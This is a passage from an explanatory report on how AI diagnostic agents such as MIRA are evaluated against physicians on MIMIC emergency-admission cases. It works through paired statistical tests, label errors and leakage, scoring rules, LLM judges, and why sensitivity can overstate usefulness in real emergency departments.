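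| Ren and colleagues | One of four downloadable models | Sequential | Notes from the remaining solved cases | 80 | 90.4% |
| Hager and colleagues, physicians | None | Full information | None | 80 | 88.8% |

Scores are safest to compare within a study, because the cases and rules stay the same. For example, Zhang and colleagues changed only the model between their two scores, and DxEvolve was tested with and without its notes but otherwise unchanged. Different studies use different cases, provide different information and prepare the models differently. DxEvolve's 90.4% does not show that it is a better agent than the one that scored 83.8%, because the 83.8% covers the whole dataset, while the 90.4% covers 80 patients after DxEvolve had practiced on the others.

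*MedGuideX* (2026) used the full-information version of the dataset, with 1,000 test cases, and told the model to name the most severe disease. A language model (an "LLM judge") decided whether each answer matched the reference diagnosis. The paper's results are not comparable with any sequential score in the table.

On the newer and broader set of diagnoses in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, the setting affected some models much more than others. Qwen 3.5 2B, a very small model, scored 82.0% with full information and 51.3% in the sequential setting, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.7% and 87.9%. Qwen 3.6 35B was ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash with full information, at 90.4%, but behind it in the sequential setting, at 83.6%. The confidence intervals imply that the full-information test used fewer cases, so the two settings may not have covered the same patients. This is unlikely to explain why one model's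 score fell by 31 points and another's by less than one.

### How MIRA works

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) contains the most detailed comparison with physicians. It introduced MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which is based on GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared.

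Ferber and colleagues built a new set of 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, partly with the methods behind MIMIC-CDM. It covers eight diagnoses:

- appendicitis (148 patients)
- cholecystitis (129)
- pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (90)
- diverticulitis (54)
- pancreatitis (52)
- urinary tract infection (49)
- pneumonia (29)
- pancreatic cancer (23)

MIRA works inside a simulated record system that follows FHIR, a standard that hospital software uses to exchange data. It starts with only the patient's main complaint, such as abdominal pain, and gets the rest of the history from a patient simulator. It has eleven tools. Six are for requesting a physical examination, blood tests, urine tests, tests for microbes, scans, and operations or other procedures. Others let it prescribe drugs, search the catalogue of procedures and, for patients with pancreatic cancer only, read a summary of earlier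 care. The "Plan" tool sends the whole conversation to a second OpenAI model, o1-preview, which was built for longer reasoning and returns a plan of the next steps. The "Admission" tool admits the patient with a diagnosis and ends the case. If MIRA hasn't finished after 20 turns, the program makes it use the "Admission" tool.

MIRA has to choose from fixed lists of 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests and 176 tests for microbes, so unlike the models of 2024, it cannot request a test that does not exist. The lists have no ready-made groups such as "complete blood count", so MIRA must request each measurement separately. Including procedures, it has more than 85,000 options.

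The record system returns the earliest result from the first 24 hours after admission. If the hospital did not do a test, the system marks it as unavailable, as in MIMIC-CDM. Kather's supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* gives the example of a patient with a cough, fever and shortness of breath. MIRA requests a long list of blood tests and receives most of the values, including a raised white cell count, but C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation, comes back as "N/A". It then requests a chest CT scan, and the report describes a dense area in the upper left lung.

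### MIRA's accuracy

MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 patients correctly, as scored by an LLM judge against the hospital's diagnosis codes. It missed two of the 148 patients with appendicitis. Accuracy was 92.3% for pancreatitis, 77.6% for urinary tract infection and 72.4% for pneumonia.

Two groups of physicians then worked through 311 of the cases. One group had four board-certified physicians, and the other had six physicians of mixed seniority. One physician from each group handled each case. Both groups questioned the same patient simulator and used the same kinds of tools, but through a screen with text fields and checkboxes.

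| | Correct diagnoses in 311 cases |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Board-certified physicians | 78.1% |
| Mixed-seniority physicians | 71.1% |

MIRA scored 87.8% on these cases and 88.9% on the full set, mainly because the mix of diseases is different. Ferber and colleagues took no more than 45 patients with any one disease, so appendicitis, which MIRA almost always recognised, makes up only 14% of the shared cases, compared with 26% of the full set. They also preserved the ratio of MIRA's correct to incorrect answers when they drew the sample. This kept the sample from being unusually easy or hard for MIRA, but it also means that the score on the shared cases cannot independently confirm the score on the full set.

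### Working through the paired comparison

Because MIRA and the physicians diagnosed the same patients, each case has one of four outcomes. The supplement gives the number of discordant pairs, the cases that one side got right and the other got wrong. The remaining two numbers follow from the overall scores. For the board-certified group, the result is:

| | Physicians right | Physicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
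| **MIRA right** | 225 | 48 |
| **MIRA wrong** | 18 | 20 |

MIRA was right in 225 + 48 = 273 cases and the physicians in 225 + 18 = 243. The 225 cases that both got right add equally to both scores, and the 20 that both got wrong add to neither. The whole gap therefore comes from the 66 discordant pairs:

(48 − 18) ÷ 311 = 30 ÷ 311 = 9.6 percentage points

McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 48 to 18 could easily arise by chance. Suppose that MIRA and the physicians were equally accurate. Each discordant pair would then be as likely to favour one side as the other, like the toss of a fair coin, and 66 tosses would give about 33 heads. The exact form of the test adds up the probabilities of getting 48 or more heads, and doubles the sum because a lead for the physicians would have been just as noteworthy:

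p = 2 × P(48 or more heads in 66 tosses) = 0.000287

If the two sides were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 3,500 such comparisons, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall gap.

The p-value does not show how large the true difference might be. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for a paired difference, where b and c are the two kinds of discordant pair and n is the number of cases:

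(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

With b = 48, c = 18 and n = 311, the interval runs from 4.6 to 14.7 points. MIRA's lead on cases of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the measured lead.

Both calculations treat the cases as independent. But each board-certified physician handled about a quarter of them, so one person's habits could have affected dozens of pairs. The interval covers chance variation between cases but not between physicians, and another four physicians might have scored quite differently.

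### Results for single diseases

The same test gives much weaker results when applied to one disease at a time. The table shows the comparison with the board-certified physicians.

| Disease | Cases | Only MIRA right | Only physicians right | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
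| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction is necessary because running eight tests makes a false positive more likely. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about one in three. Ferber and colleagues used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven, and so on. For pancreatitis, this gives 0.039 × 8 = 0.31, far above the usual limit of 0.05, and no other disease comes closer to that limit. The main article describes the pancreatitis result as significant at the 0.05 level, but this is true only before the correction.

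The numbers are too small to tell whether MIRA and the physicians were equally good at each disease. In pancreatitis, all nine discordant pairs would have had to favour MIRA for the result to be significant after correction. In appendicitis, all five discordant pairs did favour MIRA, but the p-value before correction was still 0.06, the lowest five pairs can produce.

MIRA was more accurate than the physicians in seven of the eight diseases and equally accurate in pancreatic cancer. Its overall lead was 30 cases, with pancreatitis and urinary tract infection contributing seven each, and pneumonia and appendicitis five each. The evidence therefore supports a lead over these physicians across all eight diseases combined, but not for any single disease.

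The lead over the mixed-seniority group was larger. MIRA was right and the physicians wrong in 64 cases, while the physicians were right and MIRA wrong in 14. That is a gap of 50 cases, or 16.1 points, with a p-value below 0.000001. (The published percentages give a gap of 16.7 points, which would mean 52 cases, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) In this comparison, the difference remained significant after correction for one disease, pancreatitis, where only MIRA was right in 15 cases and only the physicians were right in one (corrected p-value 0.004). Appendicitis came close, at 0.055.

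The same problem of small numbers affects a test of MIRA's stability. Ferber and colleagues reran 80 cases, ten for each disease, with six changes to the simulated patient. In some runs the patient was very anxious or convinced of having cancer, and in others the patient spoke only German or French. Average accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10.0 points, depending on the change. Changing the patient's sex caused the largest drop, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 17.5 points. The p-value after Holm's correction was 0.129, and the team concluded that performance was stable. But a real drop of ten points could easily fail to reach significance with 80 cases, so the test does not establish that performance was stable.

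### Which tests MIRA and the physicians ordered

Ferber and colleagues also compared the tests each side requested with those the hospital had recorded in the first 24 hours. The average patient had about 36 different blood measurements, one or two scans and one test for microbes.

| Share of the recorded items requested | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed-seniority physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
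| Physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Blood tests | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Imaging | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA requested more of the recorded blood tests than the board-certified physicians did, typically seven more per patient. For imaging, MIRA and the physicians requested the same share of the recorded scans in most of the 311 cases. The physicians requested a larger share in 45 cases, and MIRA did in 22. There was no reliable difference in tests for microbes.

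The physicians also ordered more scans that the hospital had not done. MIRA ordered fewer of these extra scans than the board-certified group in 130 cases and more in 22. However, MIRA more often ordered extra blood tests. Ferber and colleagues combined missed and extra tests in a single measure that penalises an extra test twice as heavily as a missed one. By this measure, MIRA was closer to the hospital's record for both blood tests and imaging, so the physicians lose their advantage in imaging once extra scans are counted.

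Matching the record is an imperfect measure of good test ordering. Kather notes in the supplement that some recorded blood tests probably came from routine panels and were irrelevant to the patient, and that the choice between an ultrasound and a CT scan can depend on what the hospital has. The physicians' low figure of 28.3% may also partly reflect how tedious it was to order tests on the study's screen. In a hospital, one order for a blood count returns a dozen or more measurements. In this study, the physicians had to tick a separate box for each one, while MIRA could list 30 names with no extra effort.

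The difference in blood tests could still help explain the difference in accuracy. In pancreatitis, MIRA missed fewer recorded blood tests than the board-certified physicians in 38 cases and more in only one. The physicians did better on imaging in ten cases, and MIRA in none, yet MIRA had one of its largest accuracy leads here. A physician who did not tick the boxes for the pancreatic enzymes, lipase and amylase, would have lacked the most useful evidence.

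In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the lipase and amylase results from the cases given to a later system and repeated the diagnosis. Accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports made no difference. MIRA may therefore have led because the physicians in its study left out these two tests, but the published figures do not show how often they did so.

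### Later systems and a second reused score

Zhang and colleagues later tested five other models in MIRA's design, without its separate planning tool, on the 551 patients who did not have pancreatic cancer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 90.7%. Qwen-3.5, the best of the four models that a hospital can run itself, scored 90.0%, and GPT-OSS scored lowest at 85.3%. These scores are slightly optimistic because each comes from the randomness setting at which the model did best. They show that high accuracy on these cases does not depend on GPT-4o. But even the highest score was only slightly above MIRA's original 88.9%, and all five models did worst on pneumonia.

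Bao and colleagues' system, Decision2Care, chooses actions without writing text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every available option, and a simple program carries out the most probable action. The program orders an individual test when the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5. On 546 admissions with 12 diseases, Decision2Care scored 86.5% and took about two seconds per case. Agents of MIRA's design took more than 90 seconds per case and scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. The most accurate one used Claude Sonnet 5.

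Bao and colleagues took their physician baseline from the MIRA study. With pancreatic cancer cases excluded, the board-certified physicians in that study had correctly diagnosed 225 of 290 patients (77.6%). Decision2Care scored 84.6% after adjustment to the same mix of diseases. The physicians and Decision2Care both had to request information, so their conditions were more alike than those of DxEvolve and the physicians of 2024.

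The patients were not the same, however. Bao and colleagues had excluded admissions in which the history revealed the diagnosis, which left only 15 of MIRA's 90 patients with pulmonary embolism. The physicians' 290 cases included 45 patients with this disease, most of whom the new filter would probably have excluded. If those histories made the diagnosis easier, the physicians' reused score is higher than they would have achieved on the filtered cases, and the comparison understates Decision2Care's lead. The adjustment also gives pulmonary embolism about a sixth of the total weight, so that part of Decision2Care's score depends on only 15 patients.

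## Whether the reference diagnosis is right and the scoring fair

Diagnostic accuracy measures agreement with the hospital's record, so an answer can count as correct even if the patient had a different disease, or as wrong because it describes the right disease in unexpected words.

### How a discharge diagnosis can mislead

Physicians settle on a diagnosis gradually, as they learn from scans, blood tests, operations and the patient's response to treatment. For MIMIC-CDM, Hager and colleagues used the first diagnosis listed in the discharge summary as the reference. Ferber and colleagues scored MIRA against the diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing.

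The reference diagnosis may be wrong, and if a patient recovers on antibiotics and goes home, the hospital may never find out. An operation helps to catch such mistakes, because the surgeon sees the organ and a pathologist can examine it. According to Hager and colleagues, surgeons removed the appendix in 808 of the 957 patients with appendicitis and the gallbladder in 465 of the 648 with cholecystitis, but they removed part of the colon in only 39 of the 257 with diverticulitis. For most patients with diverticulitis or pancreatitis, the reference diagnosis depends on scans, blood tests and clinical judgement.

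The diagnosis may also depend on findings made after the emergency visit. A physician may reasonably suspect cholecystitis in the evening, and a scan the next morning may show pancreatitis. Scoring against the final diagnosis counts the physician's first answer as an error. A reviewer of the MIRA paper raised this objection and called the discharge diagnosis an imperfect benchmark for judgement in real time. Ferber and colleagues replied that they had selected cases using both the first emergency diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis, which excluded patients admitted with a completely different working diagnosis. They also acknowledged that billing priorities can influence discharge codes.

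Finally, the reference diagnosis may be only one of the patient's conditions. Hager and colleagues excluded patients with more than one of the four diseases they studied, but kept those who also had other illnesses. Of the 538 patients with pancreatitis, 103 had their gallbladder removed, most likely because gallstones had caused the pancreatitis. A model that answers "gallstones" for such a patient has found a real condition, and probably the cause of the illness, but scores nothing. It also scores nothing for "gallstones and pancreatitis", because only the first diagnosis counts.

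The same reviewer asked for a panel of emergency physicians to diagnose some of MIRA's cases from the initial information alone. Instead, Ferber and colleagues had one board-certified physician check 90 cases, about 30% of those that both MIRA and the physicians had worked on. This physician agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90, so frequent, obvious errors in the records are unlikely. But the physician read the same test results as the hospital's staff, so a mistake in a radiology report could have misled both.

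### Evidence shared by the record and the model

Incorporation bias arises when the evidence used to set the reference diagnosis is also part of what researchers are testing. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this often happens when clinical judgement supplies the reference, because the clinician has often used the very test under study. This usually leads researchers to overestimate accuracy. The Boston study doesn't have incorporation bias in the strict sense, which requires the tested result itself to form part of the reference, because no language model's answer went into the records. But the hospital's physicians used many of the same scans and blood tests to make their diagnoses that the models later received, which makes agreement more likely.

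For patients with appendicitis in MIMIC-CDM, the model reads the same radiology report that the surgeons read before making the diagnosis. Hager and colleagues found that the reports of 791 of the 957 patients (82.7%) directly describe the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. A program that only searched the reports for such phrases could therefore recognise up to 82.7% of these patients. In the sequential setting, OASST recognised 82.0%.

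Emergency physicians receive radiology reports too, so giving them to a model is fair. But success on these 791 patients mainly shows that a model can understand a radiologist's description. The other 166, whose reports lack such a description, would be a harder test, and scoring them separately would show more about what the model itself contributes.

Withholding the shared evidence from the people who set the reference diagnosis creates a different problem, because they may then get the diagnosis wrong. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a study of two bowel scans, explains that the scans' measured accuracy may be too high if an expert panel sees them, but that the panel may misdiagnose patients if it doesn't. A panel that had to identify appendicitis without the CT report would face the same difficulty.

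Dental research shows how much the source of the reference diagnosis can affect measured accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference diagnosis came from a person reading the same image the system analyzed, or its origin was unclear. One commercial product detected 92.3% of diseased cases when experts had labeled the same images, but only 47.9% when the labels came from three-dimensional scans read without knowledge of the product's output. Hospital diagnoses usually draw on more than one image, so the gap may be much smaller for them.

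### Whether masking the disease name removes label leakage

Label leakage occurs when the input contains text that gives away the reference diagnosis. The obvious remedy is to remove the disease's name. In MIMIC-CDM, three underscores replace the name of each patient's own main diagnosis, but the names of other diseases can remain. If a report rules out diverticulitis by name and has underscores elsewhere, a reader has fewer diagnoses left to consider.

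Newer projects use similar methods. *VeriDx* (2026) has a language model check whether the first description of the patient directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and removes the phrase if it does. *MMRareBench* (2026), a test on rare diseases, replaces the disease's name and its known aliases with a placeholder.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) tested how well this kind of masking works on emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV with 50 groups of diagnoses. A language model wrote a summary of each case, and a filter rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis. Of those that passed, 46.9% still contained a word from the diagnosis.

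The team then deleted the diagnosis terms from every version of the cases, which lowered the accuracy of four language models by three to five percentage points. The models were still far more accurate with the history from the discharge summary than with information recorded mostly on arrival. The deletion did not reduce this advantage, which was 19.8 points before and 20.3 points after. Some of the advantage may come from facts that a physician could have learned by questioning the patient, so it may not all be leakage.

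The remaining clues were ordinary clinical words, such as "melena" (black stools), which pointed to bleeding in the digestive tract, and "flatus" (intestinal gas), which pointed to a blocked intestine. Searching for disease names would miss these words, and deleting every such symptom would remove most of the patient's history.

Masking can even add a clue. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the words in the summaries. It was right for 49.1% of the unmasked summaries and 52.5% of those with a placeholder, probably because physicians name some diseases more often than others. Deleting the masked terms instead did not have this effect. The underscores in MIMIC-CDM may be a weaker clue than a special placeholder because they also replace names and other personal details, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that dataset.

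### The effect of wrong labels on accuracy

The effect of wrong reference diagnoses depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes. Suppose first that its errors are independent of the record's. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *e* the share of cases with a wrong reference diagnosis, and *q* the probability that the model's answer matches the record when both are wrong. Then:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e × q

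The first term covers cases where the model and the record are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong in the same way.

Take a model with a true accuracy of 90% and a dataset with 5% wrong labels. If there are four possible diseases and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, *q* is one third:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 × ⅓ = 0.857

If 5% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, even a perfect model would score only 95%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 85.7%, and physicians with a true accuracy of 80% would score 76.3%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.3, but the more accurate side stays ahead. Independent errors in the reference diagnoses therefore cannot explain a model's lead, apart from chance variation.

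Errors that a model shares with the record have the opposite effect. The table compares two models on 1,200 cases, of which 60 have the wrong label. Both models correctly diagnose 90% of the patients whose label is correct. The first model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, while the second model gives the same wrong diagnosis as the label in all 60 mislabeled cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
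|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the 1,140 correctly labeled cases | 1,026 | 1,026 |
| Right answers in the 60 wrongly labeled cases | 54 | 0 |
| Answers that repeat the record's error | 2 | 60 |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 85.7% | 90.5% |

The second model is less accurate but scores higher. In general, a score is too high if the model repeats the record's errors more often than it names the true disease in the wrongly labeled cases:

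measured accuracy − true accuracy = e × (share of wrong labels repeated − share of wrong labels corrected)

Alkhattab and Bokhary reach a similar conclusion about sensitivity. Errors in the reference diagnosis make the model's sensitivity look too low when they are independent of the model's errors, but can make it look too high when the model shares them. Researchers cannot tell from the score alone which has happened. They need evidence that the model did not see, such as a pathologist's examination of the removed appendix.

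A model can easily make the same errors as the recorded diagnosis, because it reads reports and a history written by the radiologists and physicians whose work led to that diagnosis. In a reader study, the physicians compared with the model may read this material too. If it misleads them as often as it misleads the model, both scores rise and the comparison stays roughly fair.

MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians was 30 of 311 cases. A wrong label inflates this lead most when MIRA repeats the error and the physician names the true disease. MIRA then wrongly gains a point and the physicians wrongly lose one, which adds two cases to the lead. Even if every wrong label had this effect, 15 of the 311 (4.8%) would have to be wrong to account for the whole lead.

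If there were 15 such cases, a random sample of 90 would miss all of them only about once in 200 tries. So the check of 90 labels makes this explanation unlikely, provided that the physician who did the check would have noticed the errors. DxEvolve's lead over the physicians of 2024 is much less secure, because it was only about one patient and a single wrong label could have produced it.

### Scoring the answer "gallstones"

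Even when the reference diagnosis is correct, scoring requires a rule for which answers match it. Meditron's usual answer for patients with cholecystitis was "gallstones". Gallstones cause most cases of cholecystitis, but many people have gallstones without inflammation and need no urgent treatment. The answer is close to the right one but leaves out the inflammation that needs treatment, so whether it counts as correct depends on the scoring rule.

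Hager and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct if it gives the name of the disease or a medically correct alternative from a list. Under this rule, "gallstones" is marked wrong. The rule is the same for every model and easy to repeat, but someone has to think of all the acceptable wordings in advance.

Another method is to give the model a fixed list of answers. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes 87 tasks built from existing clinical datasets, among them classification tasks, in which a model chooses from set labels. For MIMIC-CDM, the list would contain the four diseases. A model that would have written "gallstones" would probably pick cholecystitis, the only gallbladder disease on the list, and score the point without knowing any more about the patient. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The model would also learn from the list that no other diagnosis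 is possible, which the 2024 reader study tried to hide by including 20 unscored cases.

Wu and colleagues took their reference labels from the original datasets. This is practical for such a large collection, but any wrong label in those datasets carries over into the new test.

Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBENCH*, score answers by diagnosis code. They built their test from MIMIC-IV and used billing codes as an estimate of the discharge diagnoses. The model may answer in codes or in words, and a program matches an answer in words to the code whose definition is closest in meaning. The team then compares the answer with the record at several levels of detail, from 21 broad chapters down to the full code.

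The table applies this method to a patient with gallstones and acute cholecystitis. It assumes that the program translates "gallstones" into the code for gallstones without inflammation.

| Level of the coding system | "Gallstones" | "Pancreatitis" | "Appendicitis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter: diseases of the digestive system | Match | Match | Match |
| Group: gallbladder, bile ducts and pancreas | Match | Match | No match |
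| Category: gallstones | Match | No match | No match |
| Sub-category: gallstones with acute cholecystitis | No match | No match | No match |

When diagnoses are scored by matching their codes, all four diseases in MIMIC-CDM count as the same answer at the broadest level. At the category level, if the patient had cholecystitis with stones, "gallstones" counts as correct and "pancreatitis" does not, which seems a reasonable way to give partial credit. But cholecystitis without stones has a code in a different category, so "gallstones" would then match only at the two broadest levels. Results from this method are hard to interpret unless the level is stated.

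Ma and colleagues also treat a patient's diagnoses as an unordered set. They measure how many of the model's diagnoses are in the record, and how many of the recorded diagnoses the model found. This is fairer to a patient with several illnesses than scoring only the first answer, but it gives a minor chronic condition the same weight as the reason for the emergency.

### Two averages from the same answers

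Hager and colleagues gave each disease equal weight when they averaged accuracy. Their counts for Llama 2 Chat in the sequential setting show how much this weighting affects the average.

| Disease | Patients | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 957 | 714 | 74.6% |
| Cholecystitis | 648 | 219 | 33.8% |
| Diverticulitis | 257 | 88 | 34.2% |
| Pancreatitis | 538 | 211 | 39.2% |

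The team reported 45.5%, the mean of the four percentages. Counting every patient equally gives an accuracy of 1,232 ÷ 2,400, or 51.3%, almost six points higher for the same model answers.

Accuracy can be averaged across the four diseases or calculated over all 2,400 patients. A program that always answered "appendicitis" would score 25% by the first method and 39.9% by the second. The two methods give the same result for the physicians in the 2024 study, because their 80 scored cases included 20 of each disease. Comparing their 89% with the model's accuracy over all 2,400 patients favors the model if it is best at appendicitis.

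### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can score a correct answer as correct even when nobody anticipated its wording. How it scores an answer such as "gallstones" depends on its instructions and the underlying model, so researchers need to check its scores against human scores.

A reviewer of the MIRA paper was concerned that both MIRA and its judges used GPT-4o, since a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own in style. The reviewer suggested having physicians rescore a sample or using another company's model as the judge. Ferber and colleagues had a board-certified physician check the judges.

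For diagnoses, the judge and the physician agreed on 96.5% of the answers. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Ferber and colleagues published for this check, assuming that a positive rating means a correct diagnosis.

| Source of the answers | Answers checked | Accepted only by the judge | Accepted only by the physician | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 104 | 2 | 3 | 95.2% |
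| Physicians | 96 | 1 | 1 | 97.9% |
| Both | 200 | 3 | 4 | 96.5% |

Two raters can also agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement achieved with the agreement expected if each rater had accepted the same number of answers at random. Here, the expected agreement is 51.4%:

kappa = (0.965 − 0.514) ÷ (1 − 0.514) = 0.928

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.901 for MIRA's answers and 0.957 for the physicians'.

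The direction of the judge's errors matters more for the comparison than its overall agreement with the physician. A judge biased toward MIRA should have accepted many of MIRA's answers that the physician rejected. The judge accepted only two such answers, and it rejected three that the physician accepted. The sample was well suited to detecting this bias because the physician considered about 40% of MIRA's answers in it wrong, compared with about 11% wrong in the main study.

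Ferber and colleagues also looked at 37 patients for whom the physician had checked both MIRA's answer and a human one. The judge agreed with the physician on both answers in 34 cases, disagreed only on MIRA's answer in two, and disagreed only on the human answer in one. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 1.0, but with only three disagreements the p-value could not have been below 0.25, so the test is not very informative.

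The team also checked their other judges. A physician agreed with 97.4% of 466 standardised drug entries, with all 17 decisions on whether procedures matched, and with 94.5% of 256 decisions on whether treatment followed guidelines.

The seven disagreements about diagnoses are too few to rule out a small bias, and another physician might have judged some diagnoses differently. But only a large bias in MIRA's favor could explain its 9.6-point lead, and the check found no sign of one.

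## Which patients the result covers

A score on past cases applies to patients like the ones in the test. MIMIC-CDM and the MIRA cases cover only patients who were admitted to one Boston hospital and whose final diagnosis was on a short list. Emergency physicians see a much wider range of patients, many of whom go home the same day.

### Selection by final diagnosis

Hager and colleagues chose the patients for MIMIC-CDM by their discharge diagnosis. An emergency department can't select patients this way, because they arrive with a complaint, such as abdominal pain, before anyone knows the diagnosis. The cause may be a kidney stone, constipation or nothing that needs treatment.

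The dataset can show how often a model recognises appendicitis in people who have it, and which of the four diseases the model confuses with each other. Zhang and colleagues found that many of their agent's remaining errors were confusions between similar diseases, such as pancreatitis and cholecystitis. But the dataset can't show how often a model would diagnose appendicitis in someone with a kidney stone, because it contains no such patients.

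This gap also affects comparisons with physicians. Suppose a model diagnoses appendicitis in almost anyone with pain in the lower right abdomen, while a physician waits for stronger evidence. The model will correctly diagnose more of the patients who have appendicitis, and its false alarms in people with minor complaints won't appear in the results.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

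Four measures separate these kinds of success and failure:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test identifies.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive answers that are right.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative answers that are right.

The accuracy figures for single diseases in MIMIC-CDM are sensitivities. A sensitivity of 95% for appendicitis means that the model recognises 95% of the patients who have it. But a physician who reads the answer "appendicitis" needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of patients given that answer who have the disease. This value also depends on the specificity and on how common the disease is.

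Suppose that 5 of every 100 people with abdominal pain have appendicitis and that a model's sensitivity is 95%. The table shows the results for 2,000 such people at two levels of specificity.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| People with appendicitis | 100 | 100 |
| Correct positive answers | 95 | 95 |
| People without appendicitis | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| False alarms | 95 | 380 |
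| Positive predictive value | 95 ÷ 190 = 50% | 95 ÷ 475 = 20% |
| Negative predictive value | 1,805 ÷ 1,810 = 99.7% | 1,520 ÷ 1,525 = 99.7% |

A positive answer is right half the time at the higher specificity and a fifth of the time at the lower one. A negative answer is reliable in both cases, mainly because so few of these people have appendicitis. The general formula, with *p* for the share of people who have the disease, is:

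positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

About 40% of the patients in MIMIC-CDM have appendicitis. With the same sensitivity, the positive predictive value would be 93% at a specificity of 95%, and 76% at a specificity of 80%. A model could therefore look dependable on this dataset even if most of its appendicitis diagnoses would be wrong in an emergency department, where fewer patients have the disease.

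### False alarms among emergency admissions

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms in a much broader group. It took all 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in admission, whatever the diagnosis, and tested models on 6,975 of them. The models had to list each patient's diagnoses from the records available at admission. The paper also analyzed six dangerous conditions separately: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding inside the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and bleeding in the digestive tract.

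Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 85% of these conditions, GPT-5.5 recognised 75% and Nemotron-550B recognised 70%. Only 25% to 28% of their alerts were correct. A clinician working from the same records recognised 78%, and 44% of the clinician's alerts were correct. A test limited to patients with these conditions would have shown Claude seven points ahead of the clinician, but not its higher rate of false alarms.

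In a random sample of 200 patients, 14 had one of the six conditions on record, and Claude raised an alert for 46. The published percentages imply that about 12 of those alerts were right and 34 were wrong. Claude's specificity was therefore about 82%, close to the value in the less favourable column of the table above.

The comparison is rough because it depends on a single clinician, who diagnosed 1,000 patients, and because Li and colleagues scored the clinician and two of the models on smaller samples than the other models. The reference also lists only the diagnoses that the hospital eventually billed for. If a physician reasonably suspects a stroke and then rules it out, the suspicion counts as a false positive. This lowers the positive predictive value of both the clinician and the models, so it doesn't readily explain the gap between them.

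A model can also miss dangerous conditions. The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on other visits from the same dataset. Its alerts were right 78% of the time, but it detected only 54% of the dangerous conditions.

### Unclear cases

Spectrum bias is the distortion in a diagnostic test's measured accuracy when the patients used to evaluate it differ in kind or severity from those it will be used on. Patients with a typical, well-documented disease are usually easier to diagnose than those with early or confusing symptoms, so a dataset of typical patients tends to overstate sensitivity.

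In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published for the MIRA paper, one reviewer objected that the team had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, although ambiguity is common in medicine. Ferber and colleagues replied that they had kept patients with vague complaints and removed patients only because of gaps in the data. For instance, the Boston record might lack a chest X-ray that a patient with pneumonia had brought from another hospital.

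The reply applies well to the last step of the selection, in which two physicians reviewed 600 cases against minimum requirements from medical guidelines and excluded 26, including 15 with cholecystitis and six with pneumonia. These exclusions could not have changed the result much, because even if MIRA had misdiagnosed all 26, its accuracy would have fallen from 88.9% to 85%.

An earlier, automated step is harder to justify by missing data. It keeps only patients whose emergency diagnosis corresponds to their discharge diagnosis. This excludes patients whose disease appeared only later in the stay, but it also excludes those whose disease was present on arrival and whom the emergency staff misdiagnosed. A second opinion would be most valuable for these misdiagnosed patients, and the MIRA study contains no evidence about them.

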